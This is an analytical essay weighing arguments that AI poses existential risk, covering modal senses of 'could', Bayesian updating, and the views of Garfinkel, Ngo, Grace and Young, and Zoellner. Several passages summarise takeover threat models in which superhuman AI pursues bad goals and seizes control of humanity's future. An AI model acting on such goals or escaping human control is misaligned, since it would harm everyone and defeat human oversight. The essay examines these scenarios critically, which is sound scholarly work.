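# The argument that AI could cause catastrophe because it is a powerful new technology, and why critics find it weak

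## What the argument says and the terms for judging it

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, argue for this in different ways. Some describe a mechanism, a chain of causes from the technology to the harm that readers can check link by link. Others give no mechanism. They argue that AI is new and powerful, that powerful new technologies sometimes do great harm nobody foresaw, and that AI could therefore destroy us. This argument is short, needs no technical knowledge and starts from premises few people would deny. Critics think it proves very little, because people could have made the same argument about many inventions that turned out well.

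Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI is a new and powerful technology.
2. Powerful new technologies can have unforeseen and very harmful effects.
3. So AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. So we should treat AI as a serious danger.

Logan Zoellner gives a still shorter version in *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak*: artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be powerful, powerful systems are unpredictable, and so "AGI could doom us all". AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called the general form the "mere possibility argument", in which someone draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action may have a certain consequence.

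The argument's first problem is the inference marked by the first "so". Premise 2 is true if some powerful new technologies have done great harm, but on that reading it leaves open whether AI will be one of them. A walker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom might reason the same way: mushrooms can be deadly, this is a mushroom, so this one could be deadly. She is right to leave it alone, but her "could" reflects how little she knows about the mushroom. If a friend then recognises it as a chanterelle, both premises stay true and the conclusion becomes false.

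The argument also jumps from very harmful effects in premise 2 to the end of humanity or of its prospects in the conclusion. No technology has yet done either. A factory accident that kills thousands of people confirms premise 2, but it is far less severe than either outcome in the conclusion.

### Three senses of "could"

The strength of the conclusion "AI could cause an existential catastrophe" depends on what "could" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot", each ruling things out on different grounds, and three of them matter here. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, so a bachelor could be three hundred years old but could not be married. It is physically possible if it conflicts with no law of nature, which allows a crewed flight to Jupiter but not travel faster than light. It is epistemically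 possible if nothing we know rules it out, so Fred could be the killer until the evidence clears him.

An AI catastrophe is logically possible, since a description of one need not contain a contradiction. Physics presents no obvious obstacle either. A Lawfare article on the case that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make against building superhuman AI points out that no law of physics keeps silicon minds permanently inferior to biological ones, and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible, but it does not show what such machines would do. Yudkowsky and Soares need further reasons for their view that the result would be disastrous.

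Most people who use the short argument probably mean "could" in the epistemic sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains an epistemic possibility as a way the world might yet turn out to be, given some body of information. What is epistemically possible therefore varies between people and over time, as their information does. Something can also be epistemically possible without being possible in the other senses. Nobody knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so both the claim and its denial are epistemically possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

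Philosophers disagree about how much it takes to rule something out, and the short argument has a problem on either view. On one view, our knowledge rules out only what it strictly contradicts, so nearly every claim that is not true or false by necessity counts as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any of us could then truly say that, given our evidence, we might be standing on the moon right now. "AI could cause an existential catastrophe" would likewise be true but almost uninformative. On the other view, a claim counts as possible only if its probability, given what we know, reaches some threshold. The sentence is then informative, but anyone who asserts it needs an estimate of the probability, and the premises about AI's novelty and power do not provide one.

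One explanation of why the short argument sounds stronger than this comes from a 2009 account by the philosophers Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, which the same encyclopedia summarises. They accept that nearly everything contingent is epistemically possible, so it would be odd to mention a particular possibility without some reason. A person who says that something might happen therefore implies that there is a compelling reason to take it seriously, and listeners supply that reason themselves. Someone who makes the short argument asserts only the trivial claim that AI could cause catastrophe, but also implies the substantial claim that there is a compelling reason to take that possibility seriously.

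A claim about what could be true can also be wrong before anyone has found the mistake. The philosopher Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who miscalculates from an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have placed the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges that the mate's claim was false. If he is right, people who say something is possible are responsible for what they could have checked as well as for what they know.

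### From "could" to "should"

Saying that AI "could" cause catastrophe is not enough to show that "we should treat AI as a serious danger", because "could" covers chances of very different sizes. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction comes to eight expected deaths, a 1% chance to 80 million, and a 50% chance to four billion. Nobody would plan for all three cases in the same way. *The Epoch of Incredulity (2010)*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind* about a puzzle over two envelopes of money, makes the general point that possibilities of any kind have little to do with subjective probabilities (a person's degrees of confidence), which are what matter most for decisions.

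In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), first published in TIME, one commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the whole dispute depended on the probability of catastrophe. He wrote that nearly everybody would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the probability were about 1%, and that everybody would join a crusade against thinking machines if it were 50% or more. Another replied that 1% of humanity is already 80 million people, not counting the children who would never be born. They disagreed about what a 1% risk would justify, but both arguments relied on a figure for the risk.

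Sometimes no figure is available. Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when they lack the probabilities or know them too imprecisely. Hansson adds a category of great uncertainty, in which people may not even know what the options or the possible consequences are, and he places the effects of unrealised technologies there. A defender of the short argument can then fall back on a rule that works without probabilities. Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, reviews several. The maximin rule tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Hurwicz rule mixes the best and worst outcomes of each option:

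value of an option = β × (value of best case) + (1 − β) × (value of worst case)

The weight β, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the best case counts. Suppose a technology is worth +100 at best and −1,000 at worst, and doing without it is worth 0 either way. Under maximin, we reject the technology. Under the Hurwicz rule with β = 0.9, it scores 90 − 100 = −10, and we reject it; with β = 0.95, it scores 95 − 50 = +45, and we accept it. The dispute is now about the choice of β, which no experiment can settle, rather than the probability of disaster.

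The results of these rules also depend heavily on which outcomes are considered. If any coherent story about a disaster counts as a worst case, maximin will forbid almost everything, including caution, since we can also imagine disasters that result from refraining from a technology. Betz reports Hansson's observation that under such uncertainty, where we draw the line between possible and impossible matters as much as which rule we choose. Betz also cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who each restrict maximin to cases that meet certain conditions.

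A bare possibility of harm is sometimes enough to justify precaution. Hansson describes a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He should heed the warning even though there is no reason to believe that it is. The possibility is enough here because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and because everybody knows what a loaded pistol does, so only the presence of a bullet is in doubt. Abandoning AI, however, would require real sacrifices, and the short argument does not explain how AI would kill us.

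### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

When someone challenges a claim that something "could" happen, its defenders often try to replace "could" with a number. In a dialogue by Hansson, a man tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill her. She answers that thousands of things could kill her, including, according to the newspapers, eggs and milk. He then gives a better argument, that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. He has now given a reference class (smokers), the group of past cases with which to compare the new one, and a base rate (about half), how often the outcome occurred in that group.

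A smaller example shows how such figures combine with fresh evidence. A commuter wonders whether her train will be late. She has kept notes on the last 100 mornings, and the train was late on 20 of them. Those mornings are her reference class and 20% is the base rate. Odds express the same figure as a ratio of late mornings to punctual ones: 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Today she finds a crowd on the platform. According to her notes there was a crowd on 12 of the 20 late mornings (60%) and on 12 of the 80 punctual ones (15%). A crowd is thus four times as probable if the train is late as if it is on time, and this 4 is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. To update, she multiplies:

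new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. Counting gives the same answer, since the train was late on 12 of the 24 crowded mornings. Evidence that is equally likely whether the train is late or on time, such as a working station clock, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

Choosing the reference class is often harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose snow fell on ten of the 100 mornings and the train was late on six of those. If it is snowing today, 60% looks like a better starting point than 20%. If today is also a Monday, snowy Mondays would resemble it even more closely, but she may have seen only one.

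With AI the choice is harder because the closest comparisons don't exist. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate of an existential threat from technology should start there. Zero is the correct count, but the starting estimate has to be above zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero and no evidence could ever raise it. People also could not have recorded any other count, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. The post acknowledges that the past is a limited guide to the future. It is still reasonable to expect people who assert a high probability to produce evidence strong enough to raise the estimate from a low starting point.

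### Arguments that claim a mechanism

Some writers do try to meet that demand. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out one such argument before disputing it. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that such systems would then take control of the future from humans. On this account, this could happen if AI became extraordinarily good at strategy or at designing technology, perhaps through a cycle of self-improvement, or if highly destructive ideas were within reach of minds only slightly better than ours.

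A critic can attack any of these steps separately, for example by arguing that systems might not pursue goals in the relevant sense. An argument with more steps can also go wrong in more places, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions. This objection has some force against a long chain of causes but none against the short argument, whose flaw is that it has too few steps to support any probability.

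Yudkowsky claims that catastrophe is more than a possibility. In his TIME article he wrote that he and many other researchers expect the death of everyone on Earth as the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances. He said he meant this not as "maybe possibly some remote chance" but as "the obvious thing that would happen". He considered survival possible, but wrote that it would require precision, preparation, new scientific insights and probably AI designed differently from today's systems, which consist of huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. A later TIME profile reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99%.

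In odds, that is 99 to 1. Someone who started from a probability of 1% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9,801 to reach it, and the observation that AI is new and powerful is far weaker than that. Yudkowsky therefore needs much stronger reasons than the short argument contains, and the forum post's objection that he offers expert forecasts instead of evidence is fair. But showing that "it could happen" is weak evidence refutes only a claim that Yudkowsky explicitly disowned. To refute Yudkowsky, a critic would have to show that people could control a superhuman system without the scientific advances he thinks necessary, or that such a system would be much less dangerous than he supposes.

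## The argument that large effects bring large risks, 2018 to 2024

A close relative of the short argument starts from the size of AI's effects rather than from its novelty and power. Several writers restated it between 2018 and 2024, at first to argue that AI is a good thing to work on, and by 2024 to argue that AI is dangerous. The later conclusion needs different support.

### Large effects and leverage

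Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, examined an early version before a London audience of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought that too little work had gone into examining why they should prioritise AI. He began with what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument:

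1. The future matters most, so an effect that lasts for generations matters more than one confined to the present.
2. Technology is likely to make the world very different, as it has over the past thousand years.
3. AI stands out among the technologies likely to bring especially large changes.
4. So working on AI is a very good way to gain leverage over the future.

Garfinkel found the premises convincing but not the step from them to the conclusion. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to say what anyone could have done early in their development to make a lasting and foreseeably good difference. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well for people living today may not have been able to do much about it. To have leverage, Garfinkel said, people need to find something whose outcome is not yet settled, is likely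 to last, and is foreseeably good or bad.

The value of working on AI depends on how much one person can change the outcome, as well as on how much is at stake. As a rough illustration, suppose a million units of value depend on how AI turns out, and one person's work can secure a ten-millionth of them. That work is worth 0.1 units. If only a thousand units depend on a vaccination campaign, but the same person can secure a thousandth of them, work on the campaign is worth 1 unit, ten times as much. Garfinkel's historical cases leave open whether people can do much to influence how AI turns out, but they show that anyone who thinks so must give some reason besides the size of AI's effects.

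### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then considered three more specific reasons for concern, starting with political instability. Countries may compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, which could make a war between great powers more likely, for example if new weapons favour attackers or if governments misread each other during rapid change. Garfinkel thought these worries plausible and important, but said nobody had done enough research to know whether AI would be destabilising. He added that even a mid-sized war might not have a large enough lasting effect to matter to someone concerned with the very long term.

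The lock-in argument is that some decisions about AI may become permanent, much as the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have shaped events long afterwards. Garfinkel was more doubtful of this argument because, apart from the major religions, he could find few choices whose effects had lasted even for hundreds of years, and fewer still where people could have predicted which choice would turn out well. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon.

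Garfinkel accepted that engineers find it hard to make AI systems behave as intended in all circumstances, but he was less sure that the resulting accidents could derail civilisation. The main published case that they could, made in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's earlier essays, often relied on a story in which a single system suddenly outstrips all others, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and takes over the world's resources to pursue it. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a sudden jump. He also pointed out that developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable, instead of giving a finished system a goal, and that people already train machines to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces.

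The face-recognition example shows that developers can get subtle behaviour without defining it, but not that the behaviour will continue in unfamiliar situations. Richard Ngo explained in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) that developers can give a neural network only a finite number of examples, and it may extrapolate from them in ways no human would. Researchers can investigate a disagreement like this one, but they would have nothing comparable to test in the claim that "AI is a big deal".

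Despite his doubts, Garfinkel still favoured work on AI safety and governance. He knew of no cause that was highly certain to bring long-term benefit, so a plausible route to such a benefit was enough to put AI ahead of most alternatives. Also, probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on these problems with very long-term effects in mind. He said that how much effective altruists should eventually spend on AI would depend on how strong the arguments turned out to be. Adding researchers to a neglected field takes few resources, so modest evidence is enough to justify it, as it was for putting down Hansson's pistol.

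### Ngo's weak and strong versions

Ngo wrote his post after a conference on beneficial AGI, where he noticed how much people's reasons for worrying about AI varied. He distinguished six arguments, without necessarily endorsing them, and ordered them roughly from the most specific to the most general. The last, the "argument from large impacts", was that even if we are very uncertain about what AGI will look like, it will probably have a very large effect on the world, and finding out how to direct that effect could be very valuable.

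The weak version is that AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. The strong version is that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and that much more intelligent entities will end up controlling our future unless we find a reliable way to prevent it. Others call this the second species argument, and Joseph Carlsmith later developed it in detail. The weak version doesn't mention harm, but the strong version gives a reason to expect it, which is that humans would lose control.

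Ngo acknowledged Garfinkel's point that the weak version also needs the claim that people can feasibly influence how AI turns out. He guessed that AI's long-term effects would be easier to influence than those of the industrial revolution, because he expected AI to develop faster, so that fewer people would hold power during the transition.

Both steps of this reply are open to doubt. Garfinkel (2023) argued in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is becoming a general purpose technology like electricity or the digital computer, and that such technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics very gradually because many frictions slow them down. He also thought AI might bring unusually profound change, most comparable to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, if it replaced human labour in most domains. AI's effects could therefore be enormous and still arrive slowly.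 Even a fast transition might not help. When a few people hold power, events become easier to steer for anyone who can reach them, but harder for everyone else. Speed also leaves less time for deliberate choices, which *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024) lists as a separate reason to fear AI.

### When the reasons change and the conclusion doesn't

Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, he said, its members should be especially self-critical, because they may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Ngo had a similar worry about finding six arguments for one conclusion. Weak arguments are easy to make up, he wrote, and a single strong one would outweigh them all.

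The reasons given for prioritising AI have changed. According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, early arguments, particularly *Superintelligence*, relied on a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, while members of the community have since made several quite different arguments. But a commenter who had taken part in the early discussions told Ngo that many of the other arguments were already present then, and that people perhaps had not written them up clearly. Ngo replied that the change might have happened because newcomers disagreed with the original arguments, because some of the original proponents changed their minds, or because readers had misunderstood what those proponents meant to emphasise. He thought the first two explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but the third would not.

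The commenter answered that even an important field would have some disagreement and some changes of mind. Changing reasons count against a concern only to the extent that they are more likely if the concern is mistaken than if it is sound. Ngo himself had given an example of a sound concern with many different reasons behind it. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental explosions, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political upheaval, and they would have been right to worry overall.

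Another reader thought all six arguments could be reduced to the claim that AI is a new technology that could create many different global catastrophic risks. He had once counted close to a hundred. This is the short argument again, and a long list of possible disasters doesn't make it much stronger without some reason to think at least one of them is likely.

### From "worth influencing" to "dangerous"

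AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) presents the argument in five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. Advanced AI is likely to have a large impact compared with other developments.
2. So it is more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term course.
3. Other things equal, developments with large effects on the future are more likely to be worth influencing.
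4. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks tractable.
5. So advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

Step 4 is the claim Garfinkel had asked for, though AI Impacts offers no evidence for it there. AI Impacts notes that how easily people can influence a development matters as much as how much is at stake, so it would be better to estimate both than to treat tractability as a yes-or-no condition. It also objects that comparing the size of impacts works best for dismissing trivial questions. Such a comparison can show that choosing a flavour of jam isn't worth half an hour, but it helps much less in choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, when both are vaguely big and one person's contribution to either is probably tiny.

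Despite the title, none of these five steps includes a risk. Grace and Young's 2024 version does, and it has only two steps: AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. They illustrate the argument with replicas of Columbus's ships.

Being worth influencing is different from being dangerous. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would be extremely dangerous, but trying to influence it would be pointless. The drafting of a constitution may be well worth influencing even if every version under discussion would be safe. Grace and Young therefore need their second premise, that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks, to argue from AI's importance to its danger.

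That premise has some support if larger effects are also more varied. Suppose we score a technology's outcome on a scale where 0 means no change and −4 or below means catastrophe, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve centred on 0. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 30,000. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 1 in 44, or roughly 700 times as likely. But if the more powerful technology is also better on average, so that its curve is centred on +4 with a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls back to about 1 in 30,000. Large effects therefore need not mean large risks if the average outcome improves enough to offset the wider spread, and we cannot tell whether it does from the size of AI's impact.

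Grace and Young name only Ngo, for his 2019 post, as having discussed the argument favourably. Ngo later added a note that his views had shifted significantly. He now groups the strong version with three other items from his list as one core argument, which does not include the weak version.

### Electricity and the butterfly effect

One of Grace and Young's own objections is that "AI will have large impacts" is too vague to assess, because "AI" is a large bundle of technologies and any large enough bundle will have large impacts. For example, the worldwide production of electricity has enormous effects compared with a world where it stops, yet we do not consider electricity producers an existential risk for that reason.

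A defender could answer that continued electricity production mostly keeps the world as it is, while AI would change it. This is a good answer, but it makes large impacts matter only because they lead somewhere unfamiliar, so the premise needs to be about unfamiliar changes instead. The revised premise would not single out AI, since electricity was once unfamiliar too. The defender also has to specify what AI's impact is relative to. In 2021, AI Impacts asked whether the comparison was with a world that never has any AI or with one that stays much as it is now, and objected that both are highly unlikely.

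Grace and Young also object that minor changes often have large effects. Leaving the house may change the course of history through the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually alters events far away, so by the argument's reasoning perhaps we should never do it. This refutes the argument only if "large impact" means any large difference to what happens later. Staying at home also makes such a difference, and we have no reason to expect its effects to be better or worse than those of going out. People who worry about AI's large impact think it will widen the range of possible outcomes, which going for a walk does not do. But then they need evidence that the wider range will include worse outcomes.

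### Powerful black boxes

Another entry on the 2024 list, "powerful black boxes", concerns how little people understand AI systems as well as how large their effects are. Developers start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms inside the finished system. Grace and Young reason that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works, and that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes powerful technology that nobody understands as an "unprecedented source" of existential risk.

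The lack of understanding, at least, has precedents. Grace and colleagues themselves mention drug development, which seems to involve trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. Farmers also bred crops and animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

Medicine supports both sides. Doctors can use a drug safely without knowing how it works, but only because researchers test it cautiously first, and Grace and Young add that AI is arguably less well understood than drugs and that more is at stake. Drug trials protect the public because a harmful drug usually injures a few volunteers before it reaches anyone else. If AI could cause a catastrophe without smaller, visible failures first, testing would give much less protection. A technology that was powerful, poorly understood and gave no early warning would be a serious reason for concern. The black-boxes argument gives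 grounds for thinking that AI is poorly understood, but it assumes that AI is powerful and does not discuss early warning.

It is also unclear how much understanding safety requires. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher points out that we can make a gas drive an engine without knowing how each atom behaves, and suggests that a high-level understanding of AI is probably enough too. Engineers can rely on high-level knowledge of gases because a few simple laws connect pressure, volume and temperature. The researcher refers to a good deal of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI systems, but mentions no comparable law for neural networks.

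Grace and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if poorly understood systems cause more accidents than well-understood ones, it doesn't follow that the accidents will be large. A chatbot may make stranger mistakes than a pocket calculator without endangering anybody. Still, the black-boxes argument is better than the argument from large impacts because it explains why developers might fail to foresee a harm. Evidence can also count for or against it, since it would become weaker if researchers learned to understand how AI systems work internally.

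### Who found the arguments convincing

Grace and Young published their list with polls on whether readers found each argument compelling. The voters had chosen to read about AI risk on the AI Impacts blog or LessWrong, so they were not a sample of the public or of AI researchers. One LessWrong commenter was surprised that AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion came last.

The votes are hard to interpret because people understood the question differently. A reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the list did not distinguish between "existential risk is possible" and "is likely". This reader had voted on whether catastrophe was likely, and often voted no. Someone with the same views could have voted yes to the same arguments if they thought the question was about possibility.

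LessWrong participants discussed asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument instead. One advised against it because the arguments are not independent, and Grace and Young also say that the arguments often do not use independent evidence. Ten independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 58, but only by 1.5 if all ten restated the same evidence.

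Grace and Young also tested the arguments on the public, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They recruited about 570 Americans through the online service Positly and surveyed them in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. Ten of the arguments came from the list. The eleventh was a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

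In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. "Large impacts" and "powerful black boxes" were among the least effective arguments at raising estimates, as Grace and Young had expected, and the argument from expert opinion was the least effective. The most effective arguments were about people using AI to impose their own values, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for human control.

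This is weak evidence that people are less moved by arguments without a mechanism. With 500 participants and eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each one, and Grace and Young call the survey "small and scrappy". How compelling people found an argument also had little to do with whether it was about danger. The control argument about music ranked third for how compelling it was, but third from last at raising estimates. One LessWrong commenter suggested that participants found it a good argument that AI will contribute to music. The results also depended heavily on presentation. In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

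## How much evidence "it could happen" provides: Logan Zoellner's objection

Grace and Young measured how much short arguments for AI risk changed people's views. In *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner, a member of the forum LessWrong, asked how much such arguments should change them. He put his own probability of "doom" at 2–20%, which he considered very low for the forum, and invited readers to change his mind. By "doom" he meant a universe populated by AI with no moral worth, such as machines that only make paperclips.

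### Bad arguments and weak ones

Zoellner sorts the arguments he knows into bad ones and weak ones. He calls an argument bad if it is a long list of claims, mostly without evidence, that nobody has organised into a single line of reasoning. His main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*, which he thinks relies on false assumptions, such as that AI will improve very suddenly. The weak arguments are versions of the short argument from AGI's power and unpredictability. He ignores the bad arguments. He counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, which is enough to double the odds, because he thinks most of them rephrase each other.

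Zoellner's standard is that a good argument fits into a sentence or two, and each of its claims is either self-evident or backed by evidence. It is self-evident that AGI will consist of atoms, but not that it will share no human values. As an example of a good argument, he disagrees with experts who say nuclear power costs more than solar power, because regulators raise the cost of nuclear plants by requiring them to be "as safe as possible". Someone who doubts this can ask how much of the cost comes from regulation, or whether any country has built reactors more cheaply. The short argument about AGI gives a doubter no comparable questions to investigate.

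But Zoellner counts too many arguments as weak. He links to a list of arguments, apparently the one by Grace and Young, and calls every item on it weak. The first item on Grace and Young's list is a version of the argument that AI systems will pursue bad goals and take control of the future. Its claims may be false, but they go well beyond the claim that powerful systems are unpredictable. One commenter offered Zoellner a fuller version of the weak argument, adding that people will get few second chances with AGI, that they have often botched big projects, and that those who have held power have often been selfish or cruel. Zoellner answered that this was the same argument in more words. But the commenter did add something, because historians can check how rulers and large projects have turned out.

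Zoellner answered more specific arguments differently. A commenter called tailcalled argued that states and companies have had to keep people alive and well because they are made up of people, and that AI will weaken this pressure by taking over people's work. Zoellner thought such arguments were better than lists, but said they assume one unlikely path for AI, when we should average over all paths. He knew of no better way to do that than expert surveys and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These answers make it hard to argue against him, because he can dismiss a general argument as weak and a specific one as improbable. Surveys don't solve this problem, because the experts who answer them need arguments of their own. If every expert deferred to the consensus, the consensus would contain no information.

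### What one bit does to 13%

Zoellner takes his starting probability from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its users then gave a 13% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. He writes that one more bit of evidence would raise this to 30%, but the correct figure is 23%:

old odds = 13/87 ≈ 0.15

new odds = 2 × 13/87 = 26/87 ≈ 0.30

new probability = 26/(26 + 87) ≈ 23%

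He may have mistaken odds of 0.30 for a probability of 30%. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Moving from 13% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, which is about 1.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio).

Both 23% and 30% are above Zoellner's own range of 2–20%. They are still consistent with it because he offers the update as an upper limit, which applies only if nobody betting on Manifold has ever heard that AGI might be bad. The bettors almost certainly have, so the 13% probably includes the argument already, and adding another bit would count it twice. If they had already updated by one full bit on the argument, their estimate without it would have been about 7%.

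Several commenters objected that 2–20% isn't low. Dagon thought it plenty high enough to influence what people do, and tup99 said it would still make AI the most important thing in the world. AnthonyC, whose own estimate was similar, wanted the whole planet to mobilise as if for total war, if that would help. They have a point, but it doesn't make the weak argument any stronger. Most of the probability that alarms them doesn't come from this argument, which accounts for only about six of Manifold's 13 percentage points even if it is worth a full bit.

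### Whether the argument deserves a bit

One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose people say "this is new and powerful, so it could be dangerous" about 80% of the technologies that end in disaster. Their saying it provides at least one bit of evidence only if they say it about no more than 40% of those that prove safe. That seems unlikely, because novelty and power are visible from the start and many safe technologies have both. If people say it about 70% of the safe ones, the likelihood ratio is only 80/70, or about 1.14, which is about a fifth of a bit and raises 13% to about 15%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that Zoellner was generous.

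A defender could reply that AI's power is itself evidence, whatever people say about it. Power does matter, since a new kind of zip fastener can't end civilisation. Suppose that every technology capable of causing an existential catastrophe is powerful, and that only one in ten of the others is. Someone who knows only that a technology has been invented, and then learns that it is powerful, should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten, which is more than three bits of evidence. But Manifold's users knew they were betting on AI, and presumably took its power into account. AI's power can help justify a starting probability, but people who have already counted it there shouldn't count it again when they update.

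A weak argument for catastrophe isn't evidence against catastrophe either, unless we would expect to have heard a better one by now. A commenter called Tarnish argued that we shouldn't expect this, because some of the best arguments explain how to build a dangerous AI, and people who know them should keep them private. Another commenter, faul_sname, replied that if software developers thought about security this way, almost all software would be full of vulnerabilities. Secrecy might explain why Zoellner has heard no strong argument, but it gives him no reason to think one exists.

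### Long arguments and long lists

One objection to Zoellner's demand for arguments of a sentence or two was that true claims often need long explanations. RobertM, a commenter, pointed out that length depends largely on what the speaker and the listener already agree on, so a newcomer needs more explanation than a specialist. He added that many details only clarify an argument, and its conclusion can still hold if they are wrong. Another commenter, TAG, replied that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make it more probable. TAG wrote that what matters is how many premises the conclusion really needs and how likely each one is, so Zoellner was "right for not quite the right reasons".

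TAG's correction is sound. Zoellner had told tailcalled that even if ten claims were each 75% likely, the probability that all ten were true would be only about 5%. This calculation is right if the claims are independent and the conclusion depends on all ten, but wrong if some are illustrations or alternative routes to the conclusion.

RobertM also tried to meet the two-sentence standard. He argued that if AI becomes capable of extraordinary science, doom is likely, because nobody knows how to give AI systems any particular set of values and most of the people building them don't see this as a real problem. He called this self-evidently true. Zoellner answered that nothing is self-evident if many people dispute it. That rule is reasonable, but it means an argument about a disputed subject needs evidence for nearly every step, and two sentences leave little room for it. RobertM's argument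 still improves on "AGI could doom us", because researchers can test whether developers know how to give a system particular values.

Zoellner's objection is stronger against long lists of possible catastrophes. One commenter argued that AI could cause a mass extinction in dozens of independent ways, and that if each had a chance of about 10%, at least one would almost certainly happen. The arithmetic is right for 44 or more ways, since the chance that none of them happens is then below 1%. Zoellner replied that there are also dozens of ways in which AI could prevent a mass extinction. He saw no reason to trust someone's list of 1,000 bad things over a prediction market or an expert survey.

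The commenter answered that there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand cures, and yet everybody dies. Dangers and safeguards indeed don't cancel out one for one, since a vaccine doesn't protect anyone from a war, and a single unprevented catastrophe is enough. But Zoellner pointed out that humanity could also die out without AGI, so the calculation has to include the disasters AGI would prevent as well as those it would cause. The assumption that the disasters are independent is also doubtful. If all 44 required people to lose control of AI, and the chance of that were 10%, the chance of at least one disaster could be no higher than 10%.

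AnthonyC defended long lists on different grounds, arguing that people trying to prevent extinction must not overlook even one plausible route to it. This is a good reason for safety engineers to read *A List of Lethalities*, but it doesn't tell them how likely any item is. AnthonyC also observed that one sufficiently strong argument can outweigh any number of bad ones. Zoellner's policy is to ignore long lists completely, so he would miss such an argument if it appeared in one.

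### Where to start

Seth Herd, who works on strategies for making AGI safe, agreed with Zoellner that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were equally incomplete and bad. He compared the debate to arguing, before the internal combustion engine was invented, about whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. As it turned out, drivers often survive and sometimes die, depending on the engineering and the pilot. Herd concluded that anyone who doesn't reason about specific designs, developers and safety strategies is basically guessing.

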